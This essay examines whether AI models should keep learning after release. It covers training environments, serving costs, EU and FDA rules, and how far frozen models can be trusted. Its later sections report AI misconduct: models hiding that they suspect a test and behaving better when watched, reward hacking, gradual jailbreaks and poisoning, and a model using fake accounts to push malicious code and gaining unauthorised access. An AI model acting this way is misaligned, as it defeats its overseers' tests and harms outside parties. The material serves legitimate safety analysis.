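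In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that memory and similar tricks don't allow radical changes, but thinks they can work for the kind of preferences Patel wants a model to learn. However, one of the tricks he lists is training a LoRA, which would change the weights for each customer. His reply therefore shows that Patel's problem may be easier than it looks, but only partly supports the claim that frozen weights can solve it.

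### Training a skill once for every copy

When a model lacks an underlying skill, developers hope to supply it before release by adding more training environments. As Patel presents their case, a model needs far more practice than a person, but the developer pays for that practice once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. A hospital has to train each new doctor from the beginning, while a developer that teaches one model to read an X-ray has taught every copy. Customers care about how quickly the model learns *within* a session, and Patel accepts that this has been improving.

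An industry has grown up to supply environments for this practice. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group. An environment might be a copy of Excel in which the model has to build a table of revenue by region, and a program compares its answer with the correct one. Others imitate Airbnb or the terminals that financial traders use. Mathematics and coding environments came first, but interviewees expected rapid growth in ordinary business tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. In September 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

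The research firm SemiAnalysis, in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, counted more than 35 companies selling environments and reported that OpenAI had bought copies of hundreds of websites. Simple copies cost about $20,000 each. An accurate imitation of a complicated product like Slack can cost around $300,000, according to one person Barber and Denain interviewed. Stephanie Palazzolo's *'Reinforcement Learning Gym' Startup, Buoyed by Labs' Appetite For Training Data* reports that investors valued Fleet, a two-year-old supplier, at $750 million.

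Barber and Denain give a usual price of $200 to $2,000 per task, and cite an estimate that developers spend about $2,400 on computation to train on each one. A skill that takes 1,000 tasks at the top price and one expensive software replica would therefore cost $4.7 million. If a million people use the skill, that is less than $5 each. But if the skill is preparing slides the way one laboratory does it, the developer would be spending $4.7 million on part of one biologist's job. The bet therefore makes sense for skills that many workplaces share. For other skills, it relies on training to produce a model that can work out the local details by itself.

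The evidence that training generalises this well was still mixed in September 2026. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research group Forethought, says that generalisation from reinforcement learning still seems fairly limited. Forethought suggests that developers might have to build environments for most parts of AI research in order to automate it, even though they know that field better than any other. But it also considers in-context learning already much more flexible and sample efficient than training from scratch, which helps Amodei's case.

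More spending won't automatically produce better models either. The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. A coding agent might search a project's later history and copy the fix a programmer made. Many website copies are also too buggy to be useful. And a model learns nothing from tasks that it always fails or always passes, so suppliers must keep producing tasks that it passes only some of the time. These problems make the bet slower and more expensive, but developers already face them in coding, where their models have improved enormously.

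Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, questioned whether learning on the job differs much from this kind of training. In his 2025 reply to Patel, he suggested that people mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, much as reinforcement learning does. They may hear this from a colleague or judge the result themselves, and an AI could learn in both ways. Greenblatt thinks current models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt, but he sees both as differences of degree that ordinary progress can reduce. When a reader asked for evidence that reinforcement learning was becoming more sample efficient, he admitted there wasn't much in public.

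Developers also have a lot of computing power to make up for the inefficiency. Greenblatt estimated that a human brain does perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, over 3,000 times as many. He guessed AI would fully automate AI research before it could learn on the job as efficiently as the best people. He also thought weaknesses other than poor on-the-job learning were holding models back on most useful tasks. In programming, for example, they were often confused or bad at working independently.

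Greenblatt only partly supports the view that frozen weights are enough. He agreed with Patel that learning on the job is very useful, and doubted that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress. For Patel's podcast tasks he recommended fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, though one round of training is far from constant learning. His reasoning makes training before release look more promising, but it also makes learning through weight changes look less mysterious. If reinforcement learning resembles learning on the job, a developer could also keep doing it after release.

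### Work that needs new concepts

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks no amount of context can replace changes to the weights. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he separates keeping track of information from building new knowledge, and accuses Amodei of addressing only the first. He argues that no set of notes could turn a 15-year-old into a world expert without twenty years of learning. He also thinks a country of human geniuses sealed in a data centre for a century would develop whole new sciences, while frozen language models would not.

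Byrnes explains why with a thought experiment. Suppose a developer trains a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then puts several linear algebra textbooks into the context window. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which in turn requires understanding matrices. The model produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers, and he thinks there are too few to build up all these ideas in a single pass. The model can write down a partial result, but it reads that result with the same weights on the next pass, so he thinks it would understand the result no better than the textbooks. A student's brain changes as she reads, so she can later understand sentences that meant nothing to her at first.

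A commenter, Alex, replied that written reasoning could get round the limit on layers. The model might find and write down a simple description of a matrix, which its early layers could take in quickly on later passes, leaving the remaining layers free for the next idea. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations that suit the way it reads and to try another when one fails. Byrnes answered that good textbooks already contain explanations like that. Alex conceded that the models of the time would fail the test but thought larger ones might pass, and Byrnes said nobody had run the experiment.

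In March 2026, he also cited mathematicians' reports that language models had solved problems without coming up with useful new concepts. AI has since proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. His evidence now looks dated, but his view could still be right, because proving a conjecture is different from inventing a concept that other people build on for decades.

Even if Byrnes is right, most jobs don't involve inventing the equivalent of linear algebra. An accountant closing a company's books applies familiar ideas to this month's figures. Byrnes himself accepts much of this. He says models have seen so much text that they can do a great deal without needing a concept from outside it. He thinks that someone who had read 2 billion lines of code, which would take about a century day and night, could, without learning anything new, do programming tasks that take a professional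 eight hours. His argument is therefore a serious objection to the idea that frozen models could carry on a century of science by themselves, but a much weaker objection to the idea that they could do most of today's office work.

Research is the obvious exception, and new versions only partly solve the problem. A developer can add a new technique to the next model's training data, but Forethought points out that today's models learned important ideas in AI from millions of blog posts, tutorials and pieces of code, while a technique that an AI invented last month would come with only a handful of papers. The developer would have to generate a large and varied set of examples for each new idea. Forethought expects this to slow AI research without stopping it. If so, frozen models would be weakest in the field where AI companies compete most directly, and a company might want weight learning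 for its own researchers well before its customers asked for it.

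## The case that developers will hold weight learning back

A company could give its own researchers a model that learns from work inside the company and still offer customers a frozen one. On this view, even if weight learning turns out to be very useful, developers will keep its riskier forms out of public products.

### Fixed weights as a safety measure

Dario Amodei gave a short version of the safety argument in a February 2026 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. Douthat asked how firmly agents' values would hold once millions of copies were working and interacting, and what would happen when agents learned more continuously. According to the transcript in StationLM's *Anthropic's Chief on A.I* (2026), Amodei replied that agents don't yet learn continuously. They meet a huge number of situations in which something could go wrong, but because their weights are fixed,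 it is as if the same person were doing every job. Their alignment (how well their goals and behaviour match what the developer intended) is therefore constant, which he said had made the problem easier so far.

Suppose Anthropic discovers in March that a model it released in January sometimes invents test results. With fixed weights, every copy has had the fault since January. If each copy had been learning from a different employer, Anthropic would have to find out which copies had the fault and where they had picked it up.

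Amodei agreed that continual learning has advantages but said it would bring new alignment problems. He doubted that it was necessary and suggested, with international treaties in mind, that people might make AI safe "by not having them do continual learning". Earlier in the interview, he had said a worldwide agreement to stop AI from helping to build biological weapons was achievable, because even dictators don't want smallpox back. He had ruled out an agreement to stop building more powerful models, because the commercial value runs to tens of trillions of dollars and the military stakes are just as high. An agreement to avoid continual learning seemed to fall somewhere in between. He was still very sceptical of it but didn't dismiss it outright.

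Such an agreement would restrict companies much less than a halt, since they could keep releasing stronger models as long as they froze each one. But they would lose little only if Amodei is right that frozen models can do nearly everything customers want. If Patel is right, companies would give up a large part of AI's economic value, and they would resist for much the same reasons they would resist a halt. Amodei was also thinking aloud rather than making a promise, and his company was working on continual learning at the time.

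The research literature supports his point about constancy. Chan, in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a 2026 talk, argues that many techniques for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single base model that doesn't change. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, define what a developer would need in order to let a model change without testing it again. Let θ be the current weights, and let *M* be a procedure that takes new data *D′* and returns a change to those weights. The procedure is δ-safe if, for every possible *D′*,

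E[φ(θ + *M*(θ, *D′*), *x*, *y*)] ≤ δ

Here φ measures how badly the updated model does on an input *x* with correct answer *y*, and E is the average over the task that the model must not get worse at. The condition is hard to meet because it must hold for "every possible *D′*", including data that an attacker has chosen. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that leaving the model unchanged always passes, provided the original model was good enough. A developer that wants to change the weights has to prove limits on the change in advance or repeat the whole evaluation afterwards. They think full re-evaluation is often impractical, because it costs too much, takes too long or needs training data that the tester doesn't have.

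### Learning inside the company, tested checkpoints outside

The most detailed forecast of how developers might hold back comes from *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of LessWrong posts by Subramani, Arike and colleagues. They worry most about updates that let an agent drift without limit and leave no readable record of what it has learned. They think AI companies are somewhat unlikely to release agents that learn this way to the general public. Their confidence depends partly on the argument for written memory. If agents with readable notes can do most white-collar jobs, a company gains little by selling something more dangerous.

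They don't expect notes to be enough for everything. Following Byrnes, they think that the hardest problems, such as mathematics or cancer research, might require open-ended changes to the weights. A company could then do the following:

1. It runs an open-ended learner internally and gives access only to highly trusted partners working on difficult research.
2. It saves a checkpoint of the learner fairly often, as fast as it can test each one thoroughly.
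3. It releases the tested checkpoint, which replaces the previous one in customers' products.

Customers would still use frozen models, but the developer would no longer stop training to make them. The arrangement would suit AI research particularly well, because the company's own researchers would supply the experience. It would suit other jobs less well, because a model that learns only inside an AI company would learn nothing about court filings or hospital rotas. It would also leave unused the record of customers' real work, which Patel thinks companies are wasting.

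Keeping a model that is still learning inside the company also concentrates the risk there. The model that had changed most since it was tested would be working on the developer's own code, possibly including the code that trains its successors. Subramani and colleagues are unsure how likely their scenario is, and they call for more research on whether the danger would come mainly from internal or public use.

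*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* makes an important exception for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The paper predicts that once continual learning is widespread, someone will release an open-weight agent with unbounded updates. If it were much more capable than the bounded agents on sale, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic might feel they had to match it. The paper's introduction adds that agents that learn only through text might be outcompeted. Developers have also weakened safety commitments before, so their caution may not last once it becomes expensive.

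*Angles of Attack for Continual Learning Safety* suggests that whichever method of continual learning arrives first could be hard to displace. If agents start out with written memory, programmers will build tools that expect text files, find ways for several agents to share those files, and read them when something goes wrong. Weight learning would then have to be good enough to justify rebuilding all of this. The post compares this to the readable reasoning that today's models write before answering, which has become useful enough that a developer would want a large gain in ability before giving it up.

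*Perspectives on Continual Learning* surveyed nine researchers, who disagreed widely and did not all answer every question. Five out of seven put the chance of widespread continual learning agents within three years below 50%. One of them gave 40%, but would have given about 65% for working prototypes kept from wide use by problems with cost, reliability or security. The group is too small to give the percentages much weight, but that answer describes the situation this forecast depends on, in which the technology exists but its problems keep it off the market.

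### Why one set of weights is cheaper

Cost is the easiest of those problems to calculate. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and with a large model this often takes longer than the arithmetic. If a hundred people are waiting for answers from the same model, the chip can batch their requests, reading each weight once and using it for all of them.

Llama 3 70B, the model in Patel's storage calculation, takes up 140 GB. Suppose that a group of chips can read 7,000 GB per second and has to produce one token for each of 100 customers. Suppose also that a set of LoRA layers takes up 0.1 GB.

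| Arrangement | Weights to read | Time | Tokens per second, all customers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 140 GB | 0.02 s | 5,000 |
| Shared model plus separate LoRA layers for each customer | 150 GB | 0.021 s | about 4,700 |
| Separate full model for each customer | 14,000 GB | 2 s | 50 |

With separate full models, each customer would wait two seconds for every token, and the chips would need a hundred times as much memory to hold the weights. The true difference would be smaller, because the calculation leaves out the key-value cache and the arithmetic, which limit how many requests a real system can batch. It would still be large enough to rule out separate full models for ordinary subscribers. LoRA layers avoid most of the delay and extra memory, although the developer needs software that can apply different layers to different requests in the same batch. An update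 shared by all customers would not make the model more expensive to serve.

The cost of testing is harder to reduce. A developer that updates one shared model every five hours, as Cursor has done, produces about 1,750 versions a year. If 1,000 customers each had layers that changed once a day, there would be 365,000. At a hypothetical $100 per test, enough for only a very light check, the annual bill would rise from $175,000 to $36.5 million. In *Continual Learning in Token Space*, Letta, a company whose own agents learn through written memory, argues that weight learning is impractical partly because every stage of training needs careful choice of data, oversight and evaluation. Letta has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the work is necessary and would recur with every update.

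Many customers would also pay to avoid change. A bank that has spent three months checking how a model handles complaints doesn't want it to handle them differently afterwards. The evidence for this preference is mostly indirect. Anthropic promises programmers that a model ID will always refer to the same weights, which suggests that some customers care about this. However, customers might accept a model that improved over time, as employers do with staff, so the preference probably matters most where someone has to sign off on the model's behaviour.

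### Other people's data in the weights

A model that learns from its users can learn from malicious ones. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, warn in *Position* that a previously safe model could drift into unsafe behaviour in two ways. Users could poison it by feeding it data chosen to change its behaviour, or it could lose its safety training by accident while learning something harmless.

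Developers that sell fine-tuning already face a version of this problem, but their customers hand over all the examples at once, so the developer can screen the whole set before training on it. Subramani and colleagues point out that someone attacking a model that learns continuously could supply innocent-looking examples one at a time over weeks. Everyone who answered the question in their survey expected continual learning to give attackers more opportunities of this kind. One respondent thought this risk was why developers hadn't already adopted continual learning, since a company can't control what its model becomes if it doesn't know what users will write.

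If an attacker poisons an update, the damage depends heavily on how many customers share the updated weights. A per-customer update harms one organisation, while a shared update reaches everybody. Shared updates are the cheapest to serve but also the most dangerous to get wrong, so a developer would want to filter the data and test the result before releasing one. A developer doing this would be making frequent new versions rather than letting the model learn freely.

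Privacy is one reason to hold weight learning back. If two law firms use the same model and it learns from both, one firm's negotiating position might turn up in advice to the other. Giving each firm separate weights would prevent that but cost more. Even then, a client might ask the firm to delete everything about an old case, and nobody knows how to reliably remove one case from a network's weights. Samuel Hammond, whose comments appear in *Perspectives on Continual Learning*, thinks that in-context learning avoids these problems. He argues that companies may not gain much by adding true continual learning while they are releasing smarter models every few months. Another difficulty he raises is that an AI with its own history of experience might have a stronger claim to moral consideration.

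Hammond doesn't rule out weight learning, though. He expects developers to try compressing a session into a small change to the weights, then check that the new model still matches the old one. Such a bounded update is a fair example of what these commercial pressures favour.

The reasons to hold weight learning back are much weaker for an organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines. A hospital that did this wouldn't be sending patients' records to a supplier, and strangers couldn't poison its model by chatting to it. It would already be paying for chips that only its own staff used, so it wouldn't give up any savings from sharing chips with other customers. If open-weight rivals break the restraint that Subramani and colleagues predict, it may well be by selling to customers like these.

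### What European law asks of a learning system

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly covers high-risk AI systems that keep learning after release. High-risk systems include those that decide who gets a loan or a job interview. The Act applies to any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

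A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that, under Article 3(23), a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) applies this definition to learning. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), a paper about AI agents in credit decisions, explains that a change is not substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

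A company that sells credit-scoring software to banks could state in advance that the model will retrain every month on which borrowers repaid, use no new kinds of personal data, and keep its error rate within a given range. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes this as an update envelope. The software can keep learning inside the envelope without a new assessment. According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), it would need fresh certification as a new system if it began to learn from loan officers' private messages and its accuracy fell below the required level. If a bank made the change instead of the supplier, the bank might become the legal provider and take on the supplier's duties, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). The same could happen to a hospital that let an open-weight model retrain itself for a high-risk use.

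Article 15(4) also requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's own biased outputs shape what it learns next. For example, a credit model that learns only from the people it approved gets no data showing that some of those it rejected would have repaid. Article 15(5) requires protection against data poisoning.

So the Act permits weight learning that a provider can describe beforehand. CodeBot, the imaginary assistant whose weights change with every correction, would be very hard to describe that way, because its developer can't say what it will be like in six months. But an ordinary coding assistant isn't a high-risk system, so these rules wouldn't normally apply to it.

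They don't yet apply to credit scoring either. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The obligations for uses such as credit and hiring now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. If weight learning arrives in 2027, it could reach many workplaces before these obligations start.

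The law may still encourage companies now to leave the weights alone and change something else. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) predicts that a business using a high-risk system might adjust its prompts rather than fine-tune it, so that it could argue it hadn't substantially modified the system, even if the effect was the same. The credit paper proposes a more principled version of this approach. Its agent may improve only its harness, the software and instructions around the model, and an automatic gate must approve each change and record its decision before the change goes live. But Article 3(23) refers to changes to an AI *system*, which includes more than its weights. If an agent's notes altered its lending decisions enough to break the rules, a regulator could reasonably call that a substantial modification too.

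### Rules for general-purpose models

Claude, GPT and Gemini come under a separate part of the Act, for general-purpose models, where the limits are less clear. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) says it is uncertain how much change turns one model into another. It cites a proposal by Hacker and Holweg to treat minor fine-tuning as insubstantial and heavier fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback as substantial. That would work for occasional changes, but a model that learned a little every day might become very different over a year without any single change being substantial.

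Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 use computing power instead. As a rule of thumb, a business that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The Commission evidently didn't have learning on the job in mind when it wrote this rule. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, so if further training takes about the same computation per token, a business that trained the model on a million tokens of its own work each week would pass the threshold after about five million weeks.

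Under the guidelines, a model that its original developer trains further is still the same model. But developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice must update their risk assessment for a model that poses systemic risks when further training materially changes what it can do. If the change is deliberate, they must finish the assessment before releasing it. A company could do this for an update every few months, but it could hardly keep up with updates every five hours unless it had shown in advance that such small updates weren't material.

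California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The largest developers can decide for themselves which modifications are substantial, but they must explain how they decide in their published safety frameworks. A developer could therefore set a threshold that daily learning never reached, but it would have to do so publicly. The law also requires those developers to address catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which matters if the most adaptable models stay inside the company.

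Neither set of rules bans weight learning, but both rely on what Goemans and colleagues call model-level governance, which consists mainly of finding and reducing a model's dangers before release. The researchers argue that continual learning would weaken this approach, and suggest also monitoring models after release.

### How medical devices get permission to change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a smaller version of the same problem in medical devices. It must authorise many devices before they go on sale, and a significant change can require a new application. Software that improves with new data could therefore need a new application after every retraining. The FDA can now authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. As *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains, the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application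 if it follows the approved procedure and the result meets criteria fixed beforehand.

Imagine software that flags possible collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan might contain three parts:

- **The changes.** The manufacturer will retrain the software every three months on new X-rays from adult patients, including images from two additional makes of scanner.
- **The procedure.** It will test each new version on 2,000 X-rays that it never uses for training, and will release the version only if it finds at least 94% of collapsed lungs and wrongly flags no more than 10% of healthy ones.
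- **The effects.** It will explain what could go wrong, such as worse results for older patients, and how the tests would reveal this.

If the next version finds 95% of collapsed lungs and flags 8% of healthy ones, the manufacturer can release it. If it finds only 92%, which is below the 94% threshold, the old version stays in use. The manufacturer would have to go back to the FDA before lowering that threshold or having the software diagnose pneumonia or read children's X-rays, because the agency hasn't agreed to any of these changes.

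A plan like this approves future versions before they exist, so the regulator has to trust the method of producing them. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* warns that the same training recipe can produce models of different quality, and proposes that developers state how often a run fails to meet its criteria. If one retraining in five misses the 94% threshold, a manufacturer that skipped the tests would soon release a bad version.

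A frontier developer could write a similar plan for shared updates. It might promise to refuse dangerous requests at least as often as the original checkpoint did, to stay within set limits on a few hundred other tests, and to withdraw any update that failed. But this plan would be harder to write, because the X-ray software does one job with a correct answer for every image, while a general-purpose agent might negotiate a lease and debug a payroll system on the same day. No list of tests covers everything the agent does, and an agent that recognised the tests could pass them without behaving the same way at work. A plan limited to one occupation would be easier to write, so a hospital's clinical assistant or a bank's credit agent might get permission to learn sooner than the general-purpose model underneath it.

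## The case that frozen models already give less assurance than supposed

A regulator who approves a list of tests in advance expects the model to behave after release as it did in the tests. Freezing the weights is supposed to justify that expectation, but some researchers think the expectation is becoming less reasonable even when the weights stay fixed. If they are right, developers who stop freezing their models will give up less safety than Amodei's argument implies.

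### What a fixed model offers a tester

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains the argument for freezing by describing a procedure. A government institute tests a model and reports on its abilities and risks. The developer then releases the same model, so the report describes the product that people use.

Suppose the institute wants to know whether M could give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Experts probe it with increasingly sophisticated requests and measure how much dangerous information they get. The answer holds until the next version if the weights are fixed, but starts to go out of date on the day of release if the model learns in use. If the test were repeated every week, a model that learns in use could get better at passing it without becoming safer, whereas a frozen model learns nothing from being tested.

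The argument for freezing assumes that the model in use has the same weights as the model tested, and that it behaves roughly as it did in the test. Freezing guarantees only the first. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat an answer as depending on the system's internal state and its input, and the weights are only part of that state. The state also includes earlier messages and stored notes, which still differ between customers, and the input may reveal to the model that it is being tested.

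### Long sessions and full memories

Researchers have documented two ways a frozen model can get worse within a session. Its performance can decline as its context window fills, a problem known as context rot. An agent that finds a clause in a 20-page contract might miss it after reading 400 pages of correspondence. A model's guardrails can also weaken over many turns. A user can start with harmless questions and build on each answer until the model complies with a request it would have refused at the start.

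Pacchiardi and colleagues have no comparable evidence for written memory, but they call similar failures plausible, partly because an agent's notes influence what it looks up next and so can reinforce themselves. For example, an agent might record that a manager once let it skip a check, skip the check the next day because of the note, and then record that skipping it is normal. The closest cases they cite come from one-off training, such as a model that mentioned goblins more often after its developer rewarded a "Nerdy" personality. Those cases are weak evidence about notes because the training changed the model's weights.

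No test before release could cover every memory an agent might accumulate. If an agent saves one of two possible notes each day, it could have any of about a billion different memories after 30 days. Most of the differences won't matter, and testing a reasonable sample may be enough to predict how the agent behaves in ordinary use. But a sample gives much less assurance against an attacker searching for the one history that makes the agent misbehave.

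Long sessions and memory make a frozen model harder to test, but developers can still study how they affect it. Developers already test models in long conversations, and could also test them with large memories. When something goes wrong, they can load the same messages and notes into the same weights and see whether it happens again. If the notes caused the problem, deleting them should fix it.

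The software around the weights can also fail while the model stays the same. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), a security blogger's summary, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter meant to catch dangerous requests, in this case about chemical and biological weapons. The company hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and testing the weights would not have revealed it.

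### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a more serious problem, because better coverage doesn't solve it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

This shows that testers can no longer assume the model takes their scenarios for real work. It doesn't show that the model was sure it was being tested, or that the suspicion changed its behavior. A careful agent might reasonably consider that it was being tested whenever a task looked odd.

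The figure also leaves out how often the model suspects a test in real use. Suppose a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, and it does suspect one in 96% of tests. If it also suspects one in 95% of real jobs, customers get almost the same behaviour that testers see. If it suspects one in only 1% of real jobs, customers hardly ever get the good behaviour that testers see nearly every time.

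Anthropic's own measure comes closer to the effect on behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. The model might have behaved better because it suspected a test, or it might have taken a risk because it thought nobody could get hurt.

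Reading what a model writes won't reliably reveal whether it suspects a test, either. In earlier AISI tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which the think tank IAPS describes in *Evaluation Awareness*, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

There is some direct evidence that awareness of being tested can make models look safer than they are. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which removing this awareness increased a model's covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour. This is the comparison cheema wants Anthropic to report for its new models.

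An improvement in test results can be hard to interpret. AISI gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left the internet connection on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release products. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because their training had improved or because they realised they were being tested.

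When a model believes it is being tested, the results can exaggerate its danger as well as hide it. The model may be less careful than in real use if it thinks its surroundings are fake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which an evaluation partner's software told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had in fact connected them to the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

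*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators now have to design tests for systems that may understand their situation and reason strategically about it. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internal workings. Evaluators could then look for a model's unwritten suspicions that it is being tested, and adjust its internal activity to suppress them. Fixed weights help because testers can run a scenario with and without the suspicion suppressed, knowing that the weights didn't change between runs. The comparison is imperfect, since the adjustment might also disturb other things.

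The trend is still unfavourable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, tracked the properties that let a monitor catch an agent doing something undesirable. Many of these properties have weakened since May 2026, some faster than AISI expected. Pre-release tests may therefore soon stop being informative, even if developers keep freezing their models.

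### Low risk because of limited ability

An outside review of Anthropic's safety case shows that little of the present assurance comes from tests of a model's intentions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models it had on 15 July, including an internal one slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low.

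The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that much of the argument in Anthropic's report depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they probably can't plan or carry out something harmful without Anthropic noticing. Finding no evidence of serious misalignment is good evidence that there isn't any if this claim is true, but much weaker evidence if it is false. Anthropic argues that its alignment assessment is robust to evaluation awareness, but the report lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

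METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

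The review was fairly lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. They objected that Anthropic's evidence couldn't rule out misalignment, but they didn't find that the models were misaligned.

METR (2025) had already relied on limited ability when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. It thought the model could in theory be doing significant misaligned reasoning that the evaluations wouldn't make obvious, but considered this unlikely because of experience with earlier models and because Opus 4 couldn't do very much. This reassurance weakens as models become more capable. In November, with far more access to internal data, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that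 catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues more generally that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on the companies' alignment benchmarks.

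All this counts against relying on a frozen model's good test results, but it counts less against freezing itself. If the best reason to think a model is safe is that it can't do much harm, it matters a great deal that its abilities don't grow after testing. Freezing doesn't fully prevent that, because better tools or prompts can get more out of fixed weights. But a model that also learned from millions of jobs could become capable of serious harm between assessments without anyone deciding that it should.

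### Whether a fixed model becomes unsafe with age

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), of the Alberta institute Amii, go further in *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* and deny that fixed systems are a safer alternative. They start from Sutton and Javed's big world hypothesis. Once an agent is in use, its own actions change its surroundings, outside conditions shift, people want different things from it, and situations arise that its training never included. They argue that a fixed policy (the agent's rule for choosing what to do) therefore gets steadily worse, so either it fails unsafely or people have to step in, which carries its own risks.

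In one demonstration, the joint of a simulated pendulum rusts. An agent that trained on the clean joint and then stopped learning fails as friction builds up, while one that keeps learning continues to control the pendulum. Frozen language models have a similar problem. A coding agent that finished training in January may keep recommending a software library in which someone found a security hole in March.

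That agent has out-of-date information, but it is still trying to write secure code. An agent that has learned from impatient users to skip security warnings has a different fault, because its goal has changed. A developer can deal with the outdated advice by releasing a new version or letting the agent look up current security notices. Continued learning might correct the advice sooner, but it could also produce the agent that skips warnings.

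Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi accept periodic retraining as a legitimate way for a system to adapt. They object that people usually decide when to retrain, which limits the system to what people have noticed, and that performance falls between retrainings. Suppose an agent's error rate starts at 2% and rises by half a percentage point a month. It reaches 5% before each replacement if new versions come every six months, but only 3% if they come every two. More frequent releases therefore prevent most of the decline, but they leave less time to test each version. Having a person decide when to make the change is also an advantage for safety, because it creates a point at which the new version can be tested.

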